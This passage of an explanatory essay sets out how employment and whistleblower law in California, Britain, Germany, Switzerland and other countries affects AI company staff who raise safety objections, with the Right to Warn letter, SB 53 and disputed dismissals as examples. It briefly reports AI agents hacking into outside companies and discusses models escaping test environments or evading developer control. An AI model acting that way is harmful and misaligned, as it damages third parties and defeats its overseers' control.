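# How Employment Law Shapes Safety Dissent Inside AI Companies

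## What safety dissent is and which laws bear on it

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which the industry calls frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind in London are among the best known. Their employees test each model before release, so they are often the first to learn that a model is dangerous or that the company is about to break a safety promise, and some of them object.

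Safety dissent is an employee's objection, on safety grounds, to what the employer is doing. Employment law affects how risky it is to object, because it determines when a company may dismiss an employee who objects and which agreements to stay silent a court would enforce. These rules vary considerably between countries, and lawmakers wrote most of them long before frontier AI models became a concern.

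### The forms it takes

An employee can raise a safety concern with a manager or through an internal reporting channel. They can also report it to an authority, such as a regulator or a state attorney general, or make it public on social media or through a journalist. They can refuse a task, such as signing off on a safety test, or resign.

People often go through several of these in turn. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but more than 80% made their last one to an outsider. The cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, which tend to miss employees whose managers listened the first time. The share of all concerns that reach an outsider is therefore probably much lower.

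It can be hard to say where a safety employee's job stops and dissent starts. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities is doing their job when they report that a model failed a test. They are dissenting if they keep pressing the finding after managers have decided to launch. Lawyers call reports made in the course of a job "duty speech". *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, points out that US states do not protect duty speech consistently, and that an employer can argue that the evaluator was only doing their job. The guide also recommends protecting employees who refuse an order that would break a law, rule or regulation. That protection would not cover an employee who refuses an order to release a dangerous model if the release is lawful.

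In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation in decline, which he called exit, from complaining in the hope of repairing it, which he called voice. Resignation is exit and the other forms of safety dissent are voice, but a departing researcher can combine the two.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that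 AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the public endorsement by key staff still at Anthropic was new. This matters because researchers who leave lose the access that made their warnings worth hearing. They no longer see new test results, and old results quickly become outdated in this field. Colleagues who speak out while still employed keep that access, but they could lose their jobs.

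### Why employees matter as a check

Users, academics, journalists and competitors all examine a model after a company releases it, but not one that the company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Internal models may also be riskier than released ones, because companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, in their own research and give them access to code and computing power that no customer would get.

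Reporting duties close part of the gap. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives these summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them.

Companies have begun to give some outsiders access to internal information. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work on their own for long periods) hacked into several companies, most seriously the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised wider access for outside evaluators. But the investigators' access depended on OpenAI's consent and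 went through its staff. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee, Tomek Korbak, was the technical point of contact for the investigation. Outside review therefore probably makes candid employees more useful, because reviewers need someone to tell them where to look.

Ganz and Koch write that in other industries whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The figure is suggestive, but fraud is a poor proxy for AI risk. Most employees know that fraud is a crime, and it leaves financial evidence. An AI researcher who thinks a model is unsafe is often making a forecast, and competent colleagues may disagree with it. Kwon and Casper are also cautious about relying on whistleblowing, which works only if an insider recognises the problem, understands that it matters to a regulator, and accepts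 the risk to their career even where the law offers protection.

Much of what employees fear also breaks no law. Using the Hugging Face attack as an example, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who had seen beforehand that the model might break out of its test environment and had told a government body. That employee could have pointed to a danger but perhaps not to a violation. Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, gives the less dramatic example of an employee who had warned early on that some models lead users into emotional attachments and contribute to psychotic episodes. This is a danger to public health, but it is far below the scale of harm that SB 53 is meant to address.

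### The Right to Warn letter

Employees of the AI companies made this complaint themselves on 4 June 2024, in an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of its thirteen signers, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, one was a former employee of Google DeepMind, and one, Neel Nanda, then worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

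One of the named signers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of vested equity (shares already earned) at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The signers argued that AI companies held much private information about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak duties to share it with governments. Without effective government oversight, they said, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help "because they focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

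They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with an employee's vested economic interests.
2. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
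3. It would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

In the last principle, the signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public.

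The signers have also found the least support for protecting public disclosure, even among people who want stronger whistleblower protection. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the think tank LawAI, warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the right employee. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help others reproduce it. LawAI suggests protecting a broad range of safety concerns but, if trade secrets are a worry, only when the employee reports them to a designated government office. Ganz and Koch, who campaign for whistleblowers, also do not recommend protecting public disclosure in the United States because, they say, it has no precedent there. They acknowledge that international best practice does protect it when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persistently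 goes unaddressed.

The letter asked companies for voluntary commitments, which they can withdraw. Legislators have since taken up parts of the letter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited it when discussing whistleblowers, and SB 53 followed within months. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for certain safety staff, a narrower version of what the signers wanted. Open dissent has also become more common. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems.

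### An evaluator with a finding

Suppose a safety evaluator has worked for a leading AI developer for three years. Part of the evaluator's pay is in shares, and the contract includes a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing confidential information. Shortly before a launch, the evaluator finds that the new model gives serious help to someone planning an attack with conventional explosives, and reports this to the managers. They read the report, decide the risk is acceptable, and launch the model.

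The launch does not clearly break any statute. While SB 53 was still a bill, LawAI used a similar example to show how much it would leave out, and the enacted law has the same gap. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not conventional explosives. The example also assumes that the company has said nothing false about the model and that its published safety framework does not mention explosives, because otherwise the evaluator might have a breach to report.

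The same evaluator could have the same finding and the same managers in San Francisco, London, Munich or Zurich. There are five things to find out in each city.

In San Francisco, the evaluator's employment is at-will by default, which means either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. In Munich, after three years, the employer would ordinarily have to show a reason for dismissal that the law accepts. Whether the law protects the evaluator's report depends on its subject, who receives it and what the evaluator believed when making it. Besides the NDA, the evaluator may have signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even when it rests on public facts. If the company retaliates through dismissal, demotion or a loss of pay, the evaluator's protection also depends on whether they can prove why. They may have the support of a union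 or a works council, a body elected by staff with legal rights to information and consultation.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how these questions overlap. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety employees: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and told NPR that all three had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR and had given him no details and nothing in writing. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access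 for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

The public accounts do not settle who is right, but they show how a dispute over dismissal becomes one over confidentiality, and then over proof. SB 53 protects reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. METR is a nonprofit, so a researcher who regards talking to it as the most responsible form of dissent available may still fall outside that provision.

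### Which country's law applies

Employees are usually covered by the employment law of the place where they normally work, wherever their employer has its headquarters. California law is therefore especially important for AI. LawAI reckons that most of the people developing the frontier models likely to create the most worrying risks work there. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in London and Zurich, and both announced offices in Munich in 2025. Google DeepMind has researchers in London, Zurich, Paris and Mountain View, California. Mistral is in Paris, DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Moonshot AI in Beijing and Sakana AI in Tokyo.

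In the European Union, the Rome I Regulation lets an employer and an employee choose the law that governs their contract, but the choice cannot take away mandatory protections of the country where the employee habitually works. If an evaluator works in Munich under a contract that names California law, German dismissal protection still applies. A temporary posting does not change the habitual place of work, so two months of testing in San Francisco would leave the evaluator under German law. An exception covers contracts with a clearly closer connection to another country.

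Britain kept the Rome I rules when it left the EU, and its statutory protection against unfair dismissal generally covers people who work in Great Britain. Swiss law also starts from the habitual place of work, but it lets the parties choose the law of the country where the employer is established, so the Zurich evaluator has more reason than the others to read the choice-of-law clause. An employer generally cannot make someone who lives and works in California accept another state's law in place of California's protections, unless the employee's own lawyer negotiated that term.

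The rule also works against employees abroad. Gantt describes SB 53's whistleblower provisions as covering staff based in California, so the evaluator in London probably could not rely on them, even after testing the same model and getting the same results as a colleague in San Francisco. A US parent company also commonly grants shares under a separate agreement governed by the law of a US state, so the Munich evaluator's job may fall under German law and a large part of the pay under American law.

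## Dismissal law: employment at will and dismissal only for cause

If the evaluator works in San Francisco and keeps pressing the finding after the launch, the managers can dismiss the evaluator immediately without giving a reason. California's Labor Code makes any job of no fixed length at-will by default, and every other US state except Montana has much the same default. The employer's reason can even be bad or mistaken, so a dismissed employee in California has to find a legal prohibition that covers the dismissal.

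### Exceptions to the at-will rule

Many of these prohibitions are anti-retaliation statutes, which bar employers from punishing a specified act, such as reporting a safety violation. Congress has passed them largely one industry at a time. LawAI cites the Federal Railroad Safety Act, which covers railway workers, and the Food Safety Modernization Act, which covers people who process or transport food. The AI industry had no such federal statute when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the bills before Congress in August 2026. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every industry but protects only employees who report a breach of a law or regulation.

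California's courts have added their own exception to at-will employment. Gordon Tameny said the oil company Atlantic Richfield had dismissed him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the state's Supreme Court ruled that an employer violates public policy when it dismisses someone for refusing to commit a crime. The employee can then sue for a tort (a civil wrong) as well as for breach of contract, and can therefore seek damages for distress and punitive damages.

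Later rulings narrowed the public-policy claim. The policy must come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation made under a statute, and it must have been fundamental and well established when the employee was dismissed. It must also protect the public. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), a manager had told his employer that his new boss was under investigation for embezzlement at a previous job. The court rejected his claim because the information served only the employer's private interest.

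*Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) is closer to an AI evaluator's situation. Green inspected aircraft parts and complained to managers, but never to a regulator, that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The court still let him sue, because federal aviation regulations on inspection existed to protect the flying public. An AI evaluator does a similar job, but few binding rules set tests that a model must pass before release.

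The evaluator with the explosives finding would therefore have to look for a policy elsewhere. A federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make explosives, but only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the learner plans one. Devin Kim, an engineer whom Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed in September 2025, is trying a related argument in court. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) alleges that he repeatedly warned managers that the chatbot Grok could give usable guidance on bombs and bioweapons. Kim believed this could break arms laws, because xAI would be giving weapons information to users whom it had reason to know were planning violence. The complaint is one side's account, but it shows how much legal work an employee may have to do to turn a warning about danger into a report of illegality. The public-policy exception is also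 little use to someone still deciding whether to speak because, according to LawAI, whistleblowers often cannot predict whether a court will apply it, even with a lawyer's help.

An employee may also argue that the employer implicitly promised to dismiss only for good cause. Under *Foley*, a court can infer such a promise from personnel policies, length of service, assurances to the employee and industry customs. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), however, the same court held that long service and good reviews do not create such a promise on their own, and a signed contract that expressly states that employment is at will usually defeats the argument. US technology companies routinely put that term in their offer letters. A company's written promise not to punish staff who raise concerns would probably give the evaluator a better case than three years of praise.

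Montana has required good cause for dismissal by statute since 1987. The requirement applies after a probationary period, which is 12 months unless the employer sets another. Good cause includes poor performance, disruption of the business and other legitimate business reasons. Lawmakers acted after juries had made some large awards, and in exchange for the good-cause requirement they limited what employees can recover. The limit is normally four years' lost wages, minus what the employee earned or could have earned elsewhere. No leading AI developer has its main laboratory in Montana.

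### Germany

In Munich the managers would need a reason for the dismissal that a labour court accepts. This protection begins after six months' service in an establishment with more than ten employees. The evaluator has served three years, but the office might be too small. German courts generally count only staff who work in Germany, so an American company with thousands of employees in California could open an eight-person office in Munich and stay below the threshold. Those eight would have only basic protection against retaliatory or bad-faith dismissal.

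According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the accepted grounds for dismissal are conduct, capability and genuine operational requirements. The employer must establish the ground it relies on. To dismiss an employee for conduct, it must usually have already warned them about similar behaviour. Reporting a failed test to a manager breaches no duty, so it could not justify dismissal. Refusing a lawful instruction or sending the test results to an outsider might justify it.

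A company has more freedom to dismiss on operational grounds. A court will check that the job has really disappeared, but it will not usually question the business decision to cut it. A developer that closed its evaluation team could therefore dismiss the evaluator, provided it had no other suitable vacancy and had chosen fairly among comparable staff. This is a realistic danger for safety staff. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

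If the employer loses, the employment continues in law and the employee can go back to work, but few do. The employee has three weeks to sue, and the court then calls both sides to a conciliation hearing, often within weeks. By then the employer is worried about back pay, which grows as the case goes on, and the employee seldom wants to return to managers who tried to remove them. At first instance, each side also pays its own lawyer even if it wins. Most cases therefore settle, with the employee giving up the job in return for money. A common starting point is half a month's pay for each year of service, which would give the evaluator six weeks' pay. An employer with a weak case will usually have to offer more.

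A court can impose the same result by ending the employment and ordering severance. The employee can request this if returning would be intolerable, and the employer can request it if the two sides can no longer work together usefully. Severance for someone with three years' service is capped at 12 months' pay. An employer need not justify its request when the employee is a senior executive with real power to hire or dismiss, and the government has proposed letting companies end the jobs of other high earners in return for severance. German law therefore gives most evaluators a strong bargaining position but seldom returns them to a job with access to the test results.

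### Britain

British law accepts five kinds of reason for dismissal: conduct, capability, redundancy, a legal bar on continuing the work, and "some other substantial reason". The employer must show which reason it acted on. An employment tribunal then decides whether dismissal was reasonable in the circumstances, and neither side has to prove that point. Tribunals allow employers some latitude. In a misconduct case, the employer must have honestly believed, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, that the employee committed the misconduct, but it need not prove that the employee did.

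Until the end of 2026, an employee needs two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts this to six months, and Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) reports that regulations have set the start date as 1 January 2027. Employees who have served six months by then will immediately gain this protection and the right to ask for written reasons for a dismissal. According to the UK government's *Factsheet* on the change, about 6.3 million employees have between six months' and two years' service. AI companies that have recently expanded in London probably have many employees in this group.

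The Act also removes the cap on the compensatory award, which has been the lower of 52 weeks' pay and £123,543. The old cap still applies if the job ends before 1 January 2027. The UK government acknowledges that the cap made no difference for most people. Tribunals made 646 awards in 2023–24, and the median was £6,746. But AI researchers earn far more than the typical claimant. An evaluator on £300,000 a year who spent a year out of work could recover less than half of the lost salary under the old rule, and possibly all of it under the new one. The award compensates only for financial loss, however. A researcher whom a competitor hires within a month has lost little salary, so any shares lost through the dismissal may make up most of the claim.

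Another reason for lifting the cap was that claimants had been adding allegations of discrimination, which has no cap, to ordinary unfair dismissal claims. Whistleblowing claims were also uncapped, so high earners had the same incentive to present an ordinary unfair dismissal dispute as a whistleblowing case. From January they can bring the simpler unfair dismissal claim without a cap on compensation.

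### France, Ireland and the Twitter dismissals

French employers need a "real and serious" cause to dismiss someone, and they must set it out in the dismissal letter. They cannot defend the dismissal in court on a different ground. The judge weighs the evidence from both sides, and any remaining doubt benefits the employee. Since 2017 a statutory scale has limited what an employee can recover. A researcher with three years at Mistral would normally get between three and four months' pay. The scale does not apply when the employer has violated a fundamental freedom or retaliated against a protected whistleblower.

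Irish law presumes that dismissing an employee after a year's service is unfair unless the employer shows substantial grounds for it. Compensation covers financial loss up to two years' pay.

Elon Musk's cuts at Twitter in late 2022 were subject to both Irish and American dismissal law. On 16 November, about three weeks after buying the company, he emailed staff to say that they would need to be "extremely hardcore". Anyone who did not click "yes" by the next day would leave with three months' severance. Gary Rooney, a senior employee in Dublin, did not click, and Twitter treated him as having resigned. In August 2024 Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which hears such claims first, found that Twitter had dismissed him unfairly and awarded him about €550,000, its largest award at the time.

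Rooney could win in Ireland by challenging the dismissal itself, but former employees in the United States generally could not sue on the basis that Twitter had lacked a good reason to dismiss them. They sued over advance notice, discrimination and unpaid severance instead. In January 2023 a federal judge sent five of them to individual arbitration under their contracts, and in July 2024 another dismissed a claim for $500 million in severance, which the company later agreed to settle. Rooney's award is a poor guide to the average Irish claim because he was well paid and had nine years' service, and he waited 21 months for it.

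### Switzerland, Japan and China

Some European countries, such as Switzerland, have weak dismissal protection. A Swiss employer may end an open-ended contract by giving notice, normally two months after three years of service. It must give its reasons in writing if the employee asks, but they need not amount to good cause. The dismissal is unlawful only if it is abusive, for instance if the employee was dismissed for making a good-faith claim under the contract. The employee must prove the abuse, although courts accept strong circumstantial evidence. Even if the employee succeeds, the dismissal generally stands and compensation cannot exceed six months' pay, which a company with billions in funding can easily afford in order to remove a critic.

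Japan and China both require a reason for dismissal. Under Japan's Labour Contracts Act, a dismissal is void if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds or is not socially acceptable, and in practice the employer has to justify it. An employee who wins is still employed and can claim back pay, though many take a settlement. China's Labour Contract Law lists the permitted grounds, including serious breaches of company rules and continued incompetence after training or a change of post, and the employer has to prove them. After an unlawful dismissal, the employee can ask for the job back or take double severance, which is two months' pay for each year of service. The law caps the monthly pay used in this calculation at three times the local average, so a highly paid researcher at DeepSeek would receive much less than two months of their real salary for each year.

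### The evaluator in four cities

In the following table, the evaluator has three years' service and works in an office large enough for German dismissal protection to apply. The table omits the special rules for whistleblowers.

| City | Reason the employer needs | Who must show it | If the evaluator wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | None, unless an exception applies | The evaluator has to bring the case within an exception | Damages, and under some statutes the job back |
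| London | Conduct, capability, redundancy, a legal bar or another substantial reason | The employer shows the reason, and the tribunal judges whether dismissal was reasonable | Usually compensation, with no cap on the compensatory award from January 2027 |
| Munich | Conduct, capability or operational requirements | The employer | The job continues in law, but most cases settle for a payment |
| Zurich | None, if the dismissal is not abusive | The evaluator has to prove abuse | Up to six months' pay |

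Dismissal rules in Zurich are closer to those in San Francisco than to those in Munich. The evaluator in Zurich gets notice and can ask for an explanation, but the company does not have to defend its decision unless the evaluator first produces evidence that the dismissal was abusive.

### Pretext and two disputed dismissals

A company that wants to dismiss a critic will rarely give the criticism as its reason. Lawyers call the stated reason a pretext when it hides the real one. A pretext can be true, as when an employer punishes only the critic for breaking a rule that everyone breaks. Even at-will employers, who do not need a reason, have an incentive to prepare one because they may later have to defend against a retaliation claim.

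OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in the technology news site The Information that it had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Two months later, in the podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security. He said he had removed a sensitive detail and sent the document to three outside researchers for feedback, which staff did all the time. When he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, he said, it pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, a timescale he considered public.

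Aschenbrenner also said that in 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against foreign theft of its models and research secrets were badly inadequate. After a major security incident, he sent it to members of the board, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. When OpenAI later dismissed him over the other document, he said, it told him that this warning was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again. He said a company lawyer had also questioned him about his views on AI and his team's loyalty. In a statement that NDTV reported, OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for the concerns he raised internally and with the board, and said it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

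If Aschenbrenner is right, the document gave OpenAI grounds to discipline him, and the memo led it to dismiss him instead of imposing a lesser penalty. Proving this would not be enough in California, because the memo was about weak security, and punishing him for it may have been legal unless the weakness broke a law. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him and could reasonably have parted with him over their disagreements. In Munich, OpenAI would have had to prove that the document was confidential and that sharing it was serious enough to justify dismissal. The earlier warning might not have helped OpenAI's case, because German courts look for a justified warning about similar conduct, and informing the board is quite different from informing outsiders.

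The other dispute concerns Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, the company told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues, who note that those issues included child safety, say she was dismissed within weeks of objecting and argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

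The timing is suspicious but weak evidence, since an executive can object to a product and also mistreat a colleague. If the accusation is true, it could justify dismissal in all four cities, but they differ in how closely anyone would examine it. A London tribunal would look at OpenAI's investigation, including whom it interviewed and whether Beiermeister had a fair chance to answer. A Munich court could require evidence of the conduct itself, although OpenAI might ask the court to dissolve the contract without giving reasons if she had real power to hire and dismiss. In San Francisco, there would be no such review unless she brought a claim that fits an exception to at-will employment.

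According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons for dismissing Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The company had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Twenty House Democrats wrote to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence.

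A German labour court would ask the same questions. Deleted messages would make it harder for OpenAI to prove what the researchers had disclosed, but German law also permits dismissal on strong suspicion of a serious breach if the employer has first given the employee a chance to respond. A duty to state reasons early also makes pretext easier to detect, because an employer cannot easily change reasons it has already put in writing. Kim's lawsuit relies partly on such a change. He alleges that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba made a series of accusations in the dismissal meeting and then withdrew them, the same week Kim had planned to present his safety concerns to the company's leaders.

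### What job security leaves untouched

A company can silence an evaluator without dismissing them. German employers may assign different work within the terms of the contract if they do so fairly. Most technical contracts describe the job broadly, so a manager could move an evaluator from testing unreleased models to writing documentation at the same salary. A British employee in this position can resign and claim constructive dismissal, but only if the employer's conduct was a fundamental breach of contract. Leaving someone out of meetings or withdrawing access to one model will often fall short of that, even though losing access may matter more to a safety evaluator than losing the job.

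In some countries, an employer can end a job without a dismissal by letting a fixed-term contract expire. German employers can generally use these contracts for up to two years without giving a reason for the time limit, according to Addleshaw Goddard. A researcher hoping for a permanent post has good reason to stay quiet about safety concerns during the term. In Britain, failure to renew a fixed-term contract counts as a dismissal, so an employee with enough service can challenge it. Independent contractors, whom AI companies also use to test models, cannot claim unfair dismissal in either country.

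Foreign staff risk losing the right to stay in the country as well as their job. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual US visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave. Britain normally gives sponsored skilled workers 60 days too. Holders of an EU Blue Card, a permit for highly qualified workers, get at least three months, or six if they have held the card for two years. An evaluator from outside the EU who is dismissed in Germany may therefore need another job long before a court decides whether the dismissal was lawful.

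## What US law lets an AI employee report

If a California company fires an evaluator for pressing a safety finding, the evaluator can rarely challenge the dismissal as unreasonable, so the case usually depends on whether a statute protected the report. However serious the danger, a statute protects a report only if the statute covers its subject, its recipient and the worker who made it.

### Federal law as it stands

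No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees who report, among other things, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". For private companies, Congress has usually legislated after a scandal, and only about the kind of wrongdoing that caused it. Sayidali and colleagues cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, prompted by the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, prompted by the 2008 financial crisis. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to private employers generally, but it protects complaints about dangers to workers, and an AI model that helps someone carry out a bombing mainly endangers other people.

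Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. It also protects employees of those companies' subsidiaries, which matters for Google DeepMind because its parent, Alphabet, is listed. Coverage of subsidiaries was in doubt until Congress settled the point in 2010. The Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026).

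A private AI developer comes under Sarbanes-Oxley once its registration to sell shares to the public takes effect. Its staff can then report some safety problems as securities problems, because a listed company has to describe its risks to investors. If the company told shareholders that it never released a model that failed a weapons test, an evaluator who knew it had released one could report suspected shareholder fraud. If the company had told investors nothing misleading, the same release would fall outside the Act.

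Dodd-Frank can help employees of private companies too, since securities law also forbids fraud in private share sales. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An evaluator who has told only a manager has no retaliation claim under the act.

The laws on government contractors may be more useful for safety dissent. One covers defence and NASA contractors, and another covers most other federal contractors. Both let employees report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An evaluator whose employer holds such a contract might therefore be able to take the explosives finding to a member of Congress or an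 inspector general. The statutes do not expressly require the danger to come from the government work, but an employer would argue that Congress intended that limit, and a court might agree.

Congress may soon widen the defence version. On 21 May 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would replace contractors' employees with a broader class of "protected individuals" (Congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026). The House listed the bill for its floor on 30 November, according to Newsroom America.

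### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any industry who report to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a breach of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. The section can therefore still protect an evaluator who misreads a statute, if the mistake was reasonable.

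The section especially helps safety staff because it applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job. It also covers reports of things the recipient already knows. The state's Supreme Court held this in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a case about a bartender who had complained to a nightclub owner about unpaid wages. An AI company therefore could not defeat a claim by showing that its managers had already seen the test results an employee reported.

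But section 1102.5 does not protect a report of danger alone, so it covers a report of the explosives finding only if the launch may have broken a law.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 was meant to fill part of that gap. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have further duties. A METR guide updated in July 2026 lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies subject to SB 53 and similar laws.

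The whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 and 1107.1 of the Labor Code, lets certain employees report that a developer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out how the law defines that risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work on a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

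- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The explosives finding fits none of these. Conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons. Someone planning a bombing would be directing the model, so it would have human oversight and remain under its user's control. The evaluator therefore could not report the finding as a catastrophic risk, even if they expected hundreds of deaths. If the same test had shown expert-level help with a pathogen, the evaluator could report it, given reasonable cause to believe that the danger was real and large enough.

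The numerical thresholds are a problem even for listed harms. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold, and that a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents could also fall outside it. An evaluator can often show that a model has a dangerous ability but can seldom estimate how many people will die because of it. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful activity can still do great harm, as atomic bomb tests in Nevada did.

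Only "covered employees" can use this chapter, meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that results in injury, and theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in injury or property loss. Our evaluator would almost certainly qualify. Other cases are harder because LawAI thinks a court could cover anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of the weights, or could cover only the few people who work on catastrophic risk.

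A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The evaluator with the pathogen finding could therefore make a fully protected report to an office with no power to stop the launch.

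Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires the company to send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. The quarterly rule may be more valuable than the monthly one, because it lets officers and directors see warnings that managers dismissed.

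An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI observes that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the chapter if the company punished them. This risk is greatest for a researcher with a sincere but poorly supported worry.

### The late amendments

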